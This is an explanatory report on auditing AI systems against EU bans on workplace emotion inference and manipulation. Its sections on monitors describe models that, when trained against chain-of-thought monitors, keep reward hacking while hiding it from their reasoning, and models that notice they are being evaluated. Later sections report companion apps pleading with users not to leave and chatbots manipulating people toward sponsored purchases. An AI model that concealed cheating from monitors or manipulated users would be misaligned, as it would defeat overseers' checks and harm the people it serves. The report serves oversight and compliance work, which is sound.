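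Suppose the support-line supplier trains its assistant on thousands of call summaries that contain no remarks about mood. Testing the assistant on more call summaries would show little about whether it follows the ban in other tasks. The supplier should also ask it to draft a performance review from the same recordings, or to advise a supervisor on whom to put on the late shift.

### When the monitor's verdict becomes the reward

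A company with a good monitor may be tempted to train its model against it. The grader would deduct points whenever the monitor reports a violation, and the model should learn to stop committing violations.

Suppose a shortcut earns the model g points, the penalty is c points, and the monitor detects the shortcut with probability d. The average gain from taking it is

g − cd

With g = 1, c = 2 and d = 0.9, the shortcut loses 0.8 points on average, so training discourages it. But a version that the monitor detects only 30 per cent of the time gains 0.4 points on average, so if the model happens to produce one, training makes it more common. The score therefore improves whether the model gives up the shortcut or takes it in a way that the monitor misses. If the phone company trained its chatbot against a judge that detects pressure on customers, the chatbot could learn to pressure them in ways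 that the judge misses.

Researchers have studied this mostly with monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, a weaker model could detect *reward hacking* by reading a stronger model's reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. When OpenAI also used the monitor's verdict in training, a little of this pressure improved both the agents' abilities and their behaviour. Under too much pressure, the agents continued to cheat but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning.

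Google obtained similar evidence by accident. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training:

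- words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more frequent;
- the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features fairly measure how much the model cheated, then for every 100 cases of cheating at the start, the model openly mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. By the end there were 126 cases, and it mentioned about 80 and did not mention 46. A monitor that relied on open admissions would have recorded about 10 per cent less cheating, when cheating had risen by about a quarter. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have been even more misleading.

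In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although two small runs are not enough to estimate the size of the effect elsewhere. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Keeping some checks out of training

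The company should therefore keep at least one monitor and one set of tests that never influence the model's training. The support-line company could break this rule without meaning to if it saved every summary that its shield blocks and later sent them to the supplier as examples of what to avoid. The shield's verdicts would then be training data, and fewer blocks would no longer be good evidence of fewer violations. Choosing between versions of a model has a similar but weaker effect. If the supplier trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it may partly be selecting for a version that the monitor misjudges.

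An auditor can ask for a list of everything used to grade or select the model, and then use a test that is not on the list. The test should also be of a different kind from those listed, because similar tests tend to make the same mistakes.

A monitor can become less accurate even if it is kept out of training. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained models on programming, mathematics and formal proofs. When the models were rewarded only for solving the task, their reasoning became less informative and the monitor less accurate on mathematics and proofs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made both worse on all three kinds of task. The paper also tested a reward for reasoning that carries more information about the answer, which largely preserved the monitor's accuracy. Some training on the reasoning may therefore be safe,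 but a developer would have to show that it is.

Recent models are also becoming harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025, around forty researchers asked developers to measure how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model (TNW, 2026). An auditor could ask for those measurements whenever a company relies on reading its model's reasoning.

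Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue that a model's written reasoning is most useful when the task is too difficult to complete without it. On easy tasks, the reasoning often does not reflect how the model reached its answer. This limits its value for the two bans, because a model needs very little reasoning to write "sounded resentful" or to tell a customer that an offer ends tonight. Reading the reasoning is more promising for detecting a plan that unfolds over many messages.

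Lindsey's team is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These monitors could detect reasoning that the model never writes down. But if a developer trained the model against such a monitor, the training would create the same incentive to evade it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that one model reasoned more and more during training about how others were grading or overseeing it. Apollo does not consider this harmful in itself, but a model would need such reasoning to get around a monitor, and it may stop writing that reasoning down.

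### Do models follow their published specifications?

When a developer publishes a specification, outsiders can test a model against it. In *SpecEval*, published in 2025, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues automated such a test. Their program extracted more than 100 statements about behaviour from developers' documents, wrote requests to test each one, and used a model to judge the answers. They tested 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

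As a minimum standard, they asked whether a developer's model satisfies the developer's own specification when judged by another of its models. A failure is embarrassing for the developer because its models are inconsistent about what its rules require. Passing proves less, because both models may misinterpret the rule in the same way.

Kutasov and colleagues tested adherence in 2026 by asking models open-ended questions about values. The models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies often choose their own names for assistants, so an auditor should test the assistant with the name and instructions it will have when customers use it.

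Sometimes the specification is at fault. For their 2025 paper *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common on requests where those models disagreed strongly as on other requests.

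Many of these cases exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the text. For example, the Model Spec required the assistant to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold help that could be dangerous. These principles conflict when a request is probably innocent but would be harmful if it were not. The model judges in the study agreed only moderately about which answers complied, so even a careful auditor could not have produced a reliable score.

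The phone company could create the same problem by instructing its chatbot to "do everything you can to keep customers" and "never pressure anyone". If a customer asks to cancel, another discount offer may follow the first instruction but break the second. More training would not help until the company decided which instruction takes priority, for instance by allowing only one offer. A one-offer limit is also easier to check, because a monitor can count offers once a judge has identified them.

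## Which controls can enforce the ban on inferring emotions at work?

A company does not have to rely on training to obey the ban on inferring emotions at work. Most of the ban's conditions are facts about what goes into a system and where people use it, and engineers can control both. A first version of the rule says that no output may attribute an emotion to an identified person at work, on the basis of that person's biometric data, unless somebody has already recorded a medical or safety exemption. For every output e and person p:

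□ (Emotion(e, p) ∧ Identified(p) ∧ Biometric(e, p) ∧ Work(p) → ◆Exempt(p))

An output can be a sentence, a score or a position in a ranking, and it counts even if nobody saves it. No single party knows whether all five predicates are true.

| Predicate | Who can know | How the answer could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | A reviewer or model judge who reads the output | The judge misses "her answers grew short", or a score called "engagement" really measures mood |
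| Identified | The deployer, who can link records to people | The deployer calls a record anonymous although its number leads to a person |
| Biometric | The provider, who knows what reached the model | The model received both voice and words, and nobody can tell which it used |
| Work | The deployer, from contracts and the staff directory | The directory leaves out job applicants, contractors and trainees |
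| Exempt | Whoever approves exemptions | The record exists, but the reason is false or out of date |

"Identified" is the riskiest predicate to rely on. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the European Commission's examples of forbidden systems include those that monitor the emotional tone of hybrid work teams. The first version of the rule would allow a team score because it doesn't identify any individual. An engineer should drop the predicate and apply the rule to everyone at work.

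### Budapest Bank

A Hungarian case illustrates several of these mistakes. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and every night its software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed how the customers had felt. The software then sorted the customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff chose whom to call back. This account comes from *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. The software also analysed silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2022). The bank used the results to rate its call handlers' work as well, according to *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, by the law firm CMS.

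In February 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €670,000, under the General Data Protection Regulation. Today's ban would not cover the customers' scores, because the customers were not at work. Whether it would cover the bank's analysis of employees is less certain. Lewis Silkin reports that the bank analysed employees' voices to measure performance, but the EDPB summary mentions emotions only for customers. If the software also scored employees' emotions, the ban would cover that use, and neither exception would apply.

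Each call had a unique number that linked it to a customer, and staff could replay the recording for about six weeks, although the bank said its system stored no identifiable personal data. The ranking also needed no field for emotion, because a list of call numbers sorted by probable anger already contains an inference about emotion.

The bank's assessments mentioned informing customers and letting them object as safeguards, but the bank told customers nothing about the analysis and had no technical means of excluding anyone from it. An auditor could have discovered this by objecting to the analysis of a single call.

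The authority also criticised the software for predicting emotions poorly, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case*. Poor accuracy is no defence against the current ban either, because software that mistakes Dana's accent for anger has still inferred an emotion. Denmark's digital agency gives the unreliability of emotion inference as a reason for the ban (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Forbudt brug af AI*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US research group, pointed out to the Dutch regulator that people often look calm when they are angry (EPIC, 2024).

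### What current models can infer

Current voice models detect strong emotions much better than mild ones. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) had synthetic voices read 353 tasks with neutral or frustrated wording and in a neutral or frustrated tone, then asked eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to judge the tone. When only the voice was frustrated, no model detected frustration in more than 3.1 per cent of clips. But seven of the eight detected strong anger in at least 73 per cent of recordings of actors speaking neutral words. When the wording of the synthetic clips was frustrated, the models reported frustration in 40 to 75 per cent of them.

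*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems on stronger emotions. Three of them, including GPT Realtime 2, reliably recognised distress, fear and sarcasm when asked directly. A text model that received only the words found distress in none of 20 attempts, so the voice systems must have used the sound. The test used only one pair of synthetic recordings for each emotion.

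Other researchers have measured different skills. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of neutral sentences spoken in emotional voices. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about videos. *EmoS* (2026) covers ten tasks in spoken emotional intelligence, and *Audio System One Model* (2026) presents a small classifier for emotion in podcast speech.

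| Test | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mild frustration in the voice only (Luo and colleagues) | At most 3.1% of clips noticed | People judged 65.3% of short excerpts correctly, where guessing gives 50% |
| Emotion in the voice only (Chen and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 34.9% correct | Guessing: 12.5% |
| Emotions people express in a single video (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-5.4: 70.4% correct; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 67.3% | Guessing: 40.2% |
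| Spoken emotional intelligence (*EmoS*) | GPT-4o-Audio: 54.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 53.6 | People: 84.8 |
| Emotion in podcasts (*Audio System One Model*) | Small classifier: F1 of 0.383 | Best general audio model without extra training: 0.311 |

An answer usually counts as "correct" if it matches the emotion that an actor intended or that listeners perceived. Neither proves what the speaker felt, and *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) notes that listeners often disagree about the emotion in natural speech.

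An employer should not treat low scores as protection, because there are several ways to raise them. Additional training raised the score of one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, from 36.5 to 80.6 on the *EmoS* test. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rewording the prompt changed one model's score by as much as 49 points. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) finds that models also judge emotion better when they can compare a recording with a reference clip. An employer may have hundreds of recordings of the same person. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, finds that suitably prompted or adapted language models now compete with specialised emotion software.

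Developers' restrictions are not a dependable safeguard either. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, described training it to refuse some inferences about speakers from their voices. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), GPT-4o's audio models refused to classify speakers by gender. But GPT Realtime 2 answered Bartelds and colleagues' questions about distress, so a refusal to infer one trait is weak evidence that a model will refuse to infer emotions. A company should check whether the system card for the model it uses specifically mentions emotion, and then test whether the model will infer emotions when asked.

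### Removing emotion functions

The simplest control is to remove every field, score and button that reports an emotion. A list of permitted fields works better than a list of forbidden ones, because a new field called "rapport" or "enthusiasm" stays out until somebody approves it. An auditor can compare the product's output with the list automatically.

The auditor also has to ask how the software calculates each permitted score and ranking, because of cases like Budapest Bank's sorted list and because labels can mislead. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* warns that developers could describe a product as only detecting smiles when it infers what people feel.

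Free text remains a gap, because a follow-up field that accepts sentences can still hold "check on Dana, who sounded resentful".

### Turning speech into text first

A stronger control prevents the language model from accessing voice recordings. The company stores the recordings where only a transcription program can open them. That program passes the words and the speakers' names to the assistant, which has no tool for fetching audio. Bartelds and colleagues observe that a system built this way cannot act on the voice "by construction". Nothing the assistant writes is then based on biometric data, provided that a transcript does not itself count as biometric data. It probably does not, but the question is unsettled.

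The transcript must contain only words and names. Some transcription programs add notes such as "[sighs]", and many record when each word was spoken. Those times reveal speaking speed, silences and interruptions, all of which Budapest Bank's software analysed. The company should remove the times, or at least round them to the nearest minute.

An auditor can test this by having an actor read the same lines twice, once calmly and once in tears. If the two transcripts are identical, the assistant receives the same input both times, so the crying cannot affect the summary. A few differences may be ordinary transcription errors, so the auditor should repeat the test with several actors and check whether the calm and tearful transcripts differ in consistent ways.

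The company loses some useful information. If Dana says "Great, another Saturday shift" sarcastically, a summary based on the transcript may report that she welcomed it. A bank would also miss the fear in the voice of a customer who is being forced to transfer money.

Current voice systems would often ignore that information anyway. Bartelds and colleagues tested four systems in the role of emergency dispatcher, and all four ended the call in every run when a crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong. The systems also approved a frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs. When explicitly told not to rely on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion, they escalated the transfer in 15 of 20 runs. Removing the voice would therefore weaken fraud checks, but do little harm to a routine summary of a billing call.

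For video calls, the company has to remove the camera images too, because GPT-5.4 scored its 70.4 per cent in the video test without any sound.

### Declared and verified settings

Some products need the user's voice, for example to coach language learners on pronunciation. The provider then has to know whether customers use the product at work. It can ask each customer to declare how they will use it when opening an account, and keep emotion functions off unless the customer declares a permitted use.

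A customer can falsely declare private use, but the provider can check the declaration by looking for signs of a workplace, such as a business invoice, a connected staff directory or a link to personnel software. This check does not require reading anyone's conversations, which matters because the Commission does not want general monitoring of deployers. To test the control, an auditor can open an account, declare private use, connect a personnel system and try to switch on the emotion functions.

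In a workplace, the safest default is to treat every speaker as a worker unless a record shows otherwise, because the staff directory does not list job applicants.

The assistant's standing instructions are another setting to check. When Bartelds and colleagues told the voice systems to pay attention to how callers sounded, the systems mentioned audible distress more often. A company that adds such an instruction to make its assistant more considerate could also cause it to make more forbidden remarks about employees' emotions.

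### Tracking data from voices and faces

If audio does reach a model, the company can label everything derived from it and use a shield to restrict where the labelled data go. The labels also have to cover the numbers a model computes from a recording, which some products store for search.

Luo and colleagues examined these numbers in two open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two recordings of the same task had the frustrated voice, using only the output of each model's audio encoder, the part that processes sound. The classifier was right 67 per cent of the time for one model and 69 per cent for the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet the models almost never reported the frustration, so an auditor who only questioned the assistant would wrongly conclude that the stored numbers contained no information about mood.

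Anyone with access to the recordings can add an emotion classifier later. The classifier in *Audio System One Model* answers twenty questions about a clip in about 13 milliseconds. The company should therefore delete the audio and the stored numbers once it has the transcript, unless another law requires it to keep them. If it must keep recordings, it can limit each task to one recording, so that no program can compare today's call with Dana's usual voice.

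### Checking the output

A model judge can read each draft and hold back remarks such as "she sounds upset". Judges make mistakes, so the company should use one only to catch what the other controls miss.

The judge should decide only whether the text attributes an emotion to someone. The monitor should use the trace to determine whether the system used biometric data, because a model's own account of what it used is unreliable. When Bartelds and colleagues asked voice systems to identify accents, most named the country that the script was about and cited pronunciation features that were not in the recordings.

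Ordinary calls are a weak test of this control. If staff are only mildly annoyed, the assistant may not detect it and so write nothing about mood, which leaves the judge untested. Luo and colleagues use the term *unperceived invariance* for output that stays the same because the model did not detect the emotion. An auditor should include recordings with strong emotion, including some where the words also express it, and confirm that the assistant can identify the emotion when asked. The auditor can also insert remarks about mood into drafts, which tests the judge regardless of what the assistant detects. The company should repeat both tests after every model update, because a newer model may detect more.

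### Evidence for an exemption

The shield can check that an exemption exists, but not that it is justified. A useful record would therefore contain:

- the medical or safety purpose, and the people and recordings it covers;
- the device's CE mark for a medical use, or a description of the specific danger for a safety use;
- the less intrusive methods that the company considered, and why they would not work;
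- the name of the person who approved it, who should not work in personnel or manage the people concerned;
- an end date, after which the shield blocks the use again.

A program can reject a record with an empty field or a past date, but a person still has to read the recorded reasons. Budapest Bank, for example, stated in its own assessment that it would make no automated decisions, but the authority found that the software's ranking influenced the staff who made the decisions.

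Some safety products need no exemption because they do not infer emotions. Wolters Kluwer mentions a headband that measures fatigue from brain waves and warns workers when they are in danger. Fatigue is a physical state, so the employer needs to ensure that the headband reports only fatigue. If the supplier later adds a score for stress or motivation, the list of permitted fields should block it.

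### A call with a customer and an employee

The ban allows a company to track the customer's anger but not the employee's. If the phone system records each party on a separate channel, the company can send only the customer's channel to the emotion software. To test this, an auditor can play an actor's angry voice on the employee's channel while the customer stays calm, and check that the software's anger score does not change. The test should include a customer on speakerphone, because the employee's voice may come back through the customer's microphone.

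If both voices are on one channel, a program has to separate them, and it will make mistakes. Suppose it attributes 2 per cent of the employee's remarks to the customer. In a call where the employee speaks 40 times, the chance that at least one remark reaches the emotion software is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

if the errors are independent. More than half of such calls would then include some analysis of the employee. Separate channels are clearly the better design.

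Scoring customers' emotions can also affect employees. A monthly count of how many of Dana's callers were angry is probably outside the ban because it describes the callers' emotions, even if it costs her a bonus. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge discusses a similar product that analyses customers on sales calls but can also pick up the salesperson's enthusiasm. The Commission tolerates such analysis for training, but according to the blog, a company with sales rankings and commission probably could not prove that the results never influenced pay or promotion. The company would have better evidence if nobody but the salesperson could open the results and the log recorded every attempt by anyone else.

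### A meeting transcriber that can also infer emotions

A meeting transcriber needs audio to produce a transcript, and it may need images to read the slides. Neither task requires the assistant that answers questions about the meeting to receive voices or faces. The provider can send the audio to the transcription program, and the transcript and shared screen, without the camera images, to the assistant.

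If the emotion function is a separate component, the provider should leave it out of workplace accounts. A switch that hides it is a weaker control, because an administrator can turn the function back on and the law is unclear about functions that are present but unused. If a single model handles both transcription and emotion, the provider cannot remove the emotion function separately, so it has to restrict the model's output to the transcript and check that the transcript contains no notes on mood.

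An auditor can hold a test meeting in which an actor cries on camera while reading last month's sales figures. The auditor then asks the assistant who seemed upset, how the team felt, and whom the manager should speak to privately. The last question matters most, because the answer could reveal an inference without naming an emotion. Apart from random differences in wording, the assistant should give the same answers after a second meeting in which the actor reads the same figures calmly.

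### A wellbeing app from an employer

Suppose an employer offers staff a voluntary app that listens to a short voice diary each evening and estimates their stress, and the employer receives no results. These limits prevent some misuse, but the app still infers emotions, and the ban has no exception for consent. The medical exception probably does not apply either, since the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress and burnout from it. Wolters Kluwer notes that employers' wellbeing programmes are often closely linked to tracking productivity.

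The app can ask people how they feel instead. If Dana rates her stress as four out of five, she has reported it herself and the app has inferred nothing. This is also easy for the auditor to check, because phones list the permissions that each app requests. An app without access to the microphone, camera or health sensors cannot collect data from them. It could still measure how Dana types, so the auditor should also confirm that it stores only her finished answers.

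### What stays unchecked

A speaker's tone can influence a model's answer even when the answer doesn't mention emotion. For one of Luo and colleagues' eight models, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the frustrated voice raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, even though the model labelled almost none of those recordings as frustrated. If an assistant with access to audio recommends who should work the late shift, Dana's tone might affect its choice in a similar way, and an output check would have nothing to block. A tester could compare recommendations based on calm and irritated recordings of the same words, but this would cover only the cases tested. It is also unclear whether the law would count such an influence as inferring an emotion.

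The controls also cover only the company's own systems. A supervisor who is allowed to listen to recordings of an employee can play one to a chatbot on a private phone and ask what mood the employee is in. Restricting who can open recordings makes this harder, but monitoring in the company's software would not log the question.

The largest gap is in the ban itself, which probably does not apply when the assistant uses no biometric data. Suppose the assistant receives only a transcript, in which Dana tells a customer, "As I have now explained three times, the credit will arrive on Friday." It can still write that she sounded resentful, and in her personnel file that remark could do her the same harm as one based on her voice. Transcripts often contain enough to infer emotion. In the emotion test in *AHELM* (2025), systems that transcribed the speech and passed the text to a language model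 ranked second to fourth, ahead of many models that received the audio.

The output check can catch these remarks if the company removes "Biometric" from its rule:

□ (Emotion(e, p) ∧ Work(p) → ◆Exempt(p))

This version is easier to enforce, because nobody has to establish what a remark was based on. But it also blocks some summaries that the law permits and an employee might want, such as a note that a colleague was upset after an abusive call and needed a break. The company could let employees approve such notes about themselves, and it should record that this part of the rule is its own policy, so that an auditor does not report every breach of it as a breach of the AI Act.

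## Which controls can enforce a ban on manipulation?

A company can comply with most of the ban on reading emotions at work by keeping recordings away from the assistant. Manipulation is harder to control, because a message such as "this offer ends tonight" can be honest or deceptive, depending on whether it is true. The legal ban also depends on impaired decisions and significant harm, which are rarely visible in a conversation log. A company therefore needs controls that cover what its chatbot writes, how the provider trains it, and what happens to the people who use it. To choose them, it first has to decide what counts as manipulation, and researchers disagree about that.

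### What each definition asks a checker to observe

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with reports that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". To apply the definition, a checker has to find out whether the system targeted a weakness and whether the person noticed the influence. The checker may be able to answer the first question from the design documents. A survey can distort the answer to the second, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

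Other accounts focus on bypassing reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats influence as manipulation if it deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can examine and reject. A checker can see whether a message gives reasons and compare its claims with the facts, but can only guess how the reader made up her mind.

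Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the concept into four parts, which different definitions combine in different ways:

| Part | Question | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did training reward the system for changing people? | The reward, the training data and a causal diagram linking them to users |
| Intent | Does the system plan its influence, or does it influence people by accident? | Experiments that change the circumstances and record whether the system adapts to keep its influence |
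| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Evidence of what the person understands |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? | A comparison with what would have happened without the influence |

A system has an incentive to change a person if its actions can affect its reward through that change. For example, a video service rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to make people want more videos. The service may never act on that incentive, and a system without one may still manipulate people because it imitates manipulative text from the internet. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat incentives more as something to remove than as proof of manipulation.

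*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intent in the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's own intention, and foreseeable effects. An auditor can find evidence of most of these without deciding whether software has intentions.

### A causal definition of deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in terms of behaviour alone, which makes it easier to test. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, S deceives T about a statement if:

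1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the statement.

T believes a statement if T acts as though it were true and would have acted differently if T had observed that it was false. S intends an outcome if S chose its behaviour to bring that outcome about. The test is whether S would be willing to behave differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

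Their example is a game in which one player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The opponent wants to attack only a weak player, but can observe only whether the player defends or retreats. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for making the move that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. Since most players are strong, the opponent does best to attack only those who retreat. A weak player then has these options:

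| Weak player's move | Opponent's response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | No attack | 2 |
| Retreat | Attack | 1 |
| Retreat, if the opponent would never attack anyway | No attack | 3 |

When the weak player defends, the opponent holds back because it falsely believes the player is strong, a belief the weak player does not share. The last row establishes intent, because the player would retreat if it were safe from attack, so it must be defending to prevent an attack.

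An engineer can apply the same test to a chatbot that writes "this offer ends tonight" about an offer with no end date. First she tells the chatbot that the customer has already decided to buy. If it stops mentioning the deadline, it was probably using the deadline to cause the purchase. Then she gives it a price list with a different date and checks whether its other actions, such as scheduling a follow-up offer, depend on the real date. She cannot rerun the customer the way she reruns the chatbot, so she would have to ask him whether he believed the claim. Sahbane and colleagues could test every possible situation because their games were tiny, but nobody can do that for conversations.

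### A nurse, a salesman and a companion app

The definitions disagree on whether three simple cases count as manipulation. A nurse tells a patient, "Go to hospital tonight or you could lose your foot." A salesman tells a customer that someone with her taste deserves the premium phone. A companion app, which offers friendship or romance with a chatbot, answers a user's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!"

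| Definition | Nurse's warning | Flattering pitch | Pleading app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, the patient knows what the nurse wants | Yes, if the customer does not notice what the flattery is for | No, the app asks openly |
| Bypassing reason | No, if the danger is real | Probably, since good taste is no reason to need that phone | Probably, since the app's "need" is no reason to stay |
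| Incentive | None that depends on frightening the patient | Commission, or training that rewards sales | Income or training reward that depends on long chats |
| Deception | No | Only if the salesman does not mean it and the customer believes it | Only if the user believes that the app needs them |
| Harm | Less than without the warning | The cost of a phone she did not need | Lost time, and perhaps dependence |

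Checking for hidden influence is a poor way to enforce the ban, because the pleading app would pass. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, make this objection using the example of guilt trips, which people often recognise and give in to anyway. Flattery may work the same way. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, cite earlier research in which flattery shaped people's behaviour even when they knew it was insincere. The European Commission also reads the legal ban as not requiring the influence to be hidden.

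Checking wording alone can't distinguish the nurse's sentence from a scam, because both contain fear, urgency and an instruction. To tell them apart, a control also has to check the context, in this case the state of the patient's foot.

### Tests that count tactics

Most benchmarks for manipulation count tactics in text. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to elicit six "dark patterns", such as flattery, favouring the developer's own products, and changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it. It tested 14 models, now old, and used three of them to judge all the answers. On average, 48 per cent of answers contained the targeted pattern, with a range of 30 to 61 per cent between models. Ordinary users would probably meet these patterns less often. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, has little to do with manipulating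 the user.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges of four turns. A model played a user with particular weaknesses, and the assistant had a goal hidden from that user. A judge model scored each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10. Four of the 13 assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was among the most capable models tested, so manipulation does not simply increase with capability. Flat denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 dialogues, while flattering feedback was common. The simulated users resisted less as the manipulation score rose, but this is weak evidence of how people would respond.

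*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides another count, from six commercial companion apps. Each app received a goodbye at the end of 200 short chats, in which a language model wrote most of the human side. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies.

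### Trials that measure choices and beliefs

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied the companion's reply. After a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60. After an open plea ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), they sent only 0.93. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

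A minute or so of extra chat is far from significant harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that small losses of time can add up to years, but the experiment lasted one session, so it could not measure that.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured purchases more directly. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Because they selected the sponsored books at random, the books' quality cannot explain the results.

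| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent instead | 40.7% | 9.5% |

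The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if the person noticed no bias. The groups in the second and third rows both used a chatbot that put sponsored books first, so the difference between them isolates the effect of persuasion, which added 34 percentage points. In the legal ban's terms, about a third of the group took a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

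It is less clear that anyone was worse off. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by only 5 percentage points. The stakes of choosing an e-book are low, as they have to be in most such trials for ethical reasons.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much it influenced people. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive. On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic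 when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was told not to deceive. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but there was no significant difference between the two versions.

The model therefore gave more than three times as many manipulative responses with no detectable extra effect. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other people. These are only correlations, and a stubborn participant may provoke more appeals to guilt. Still, a company that cuts its count of manipulative tactics by two-thirds should not claim to have reduced its influence by the same amount.

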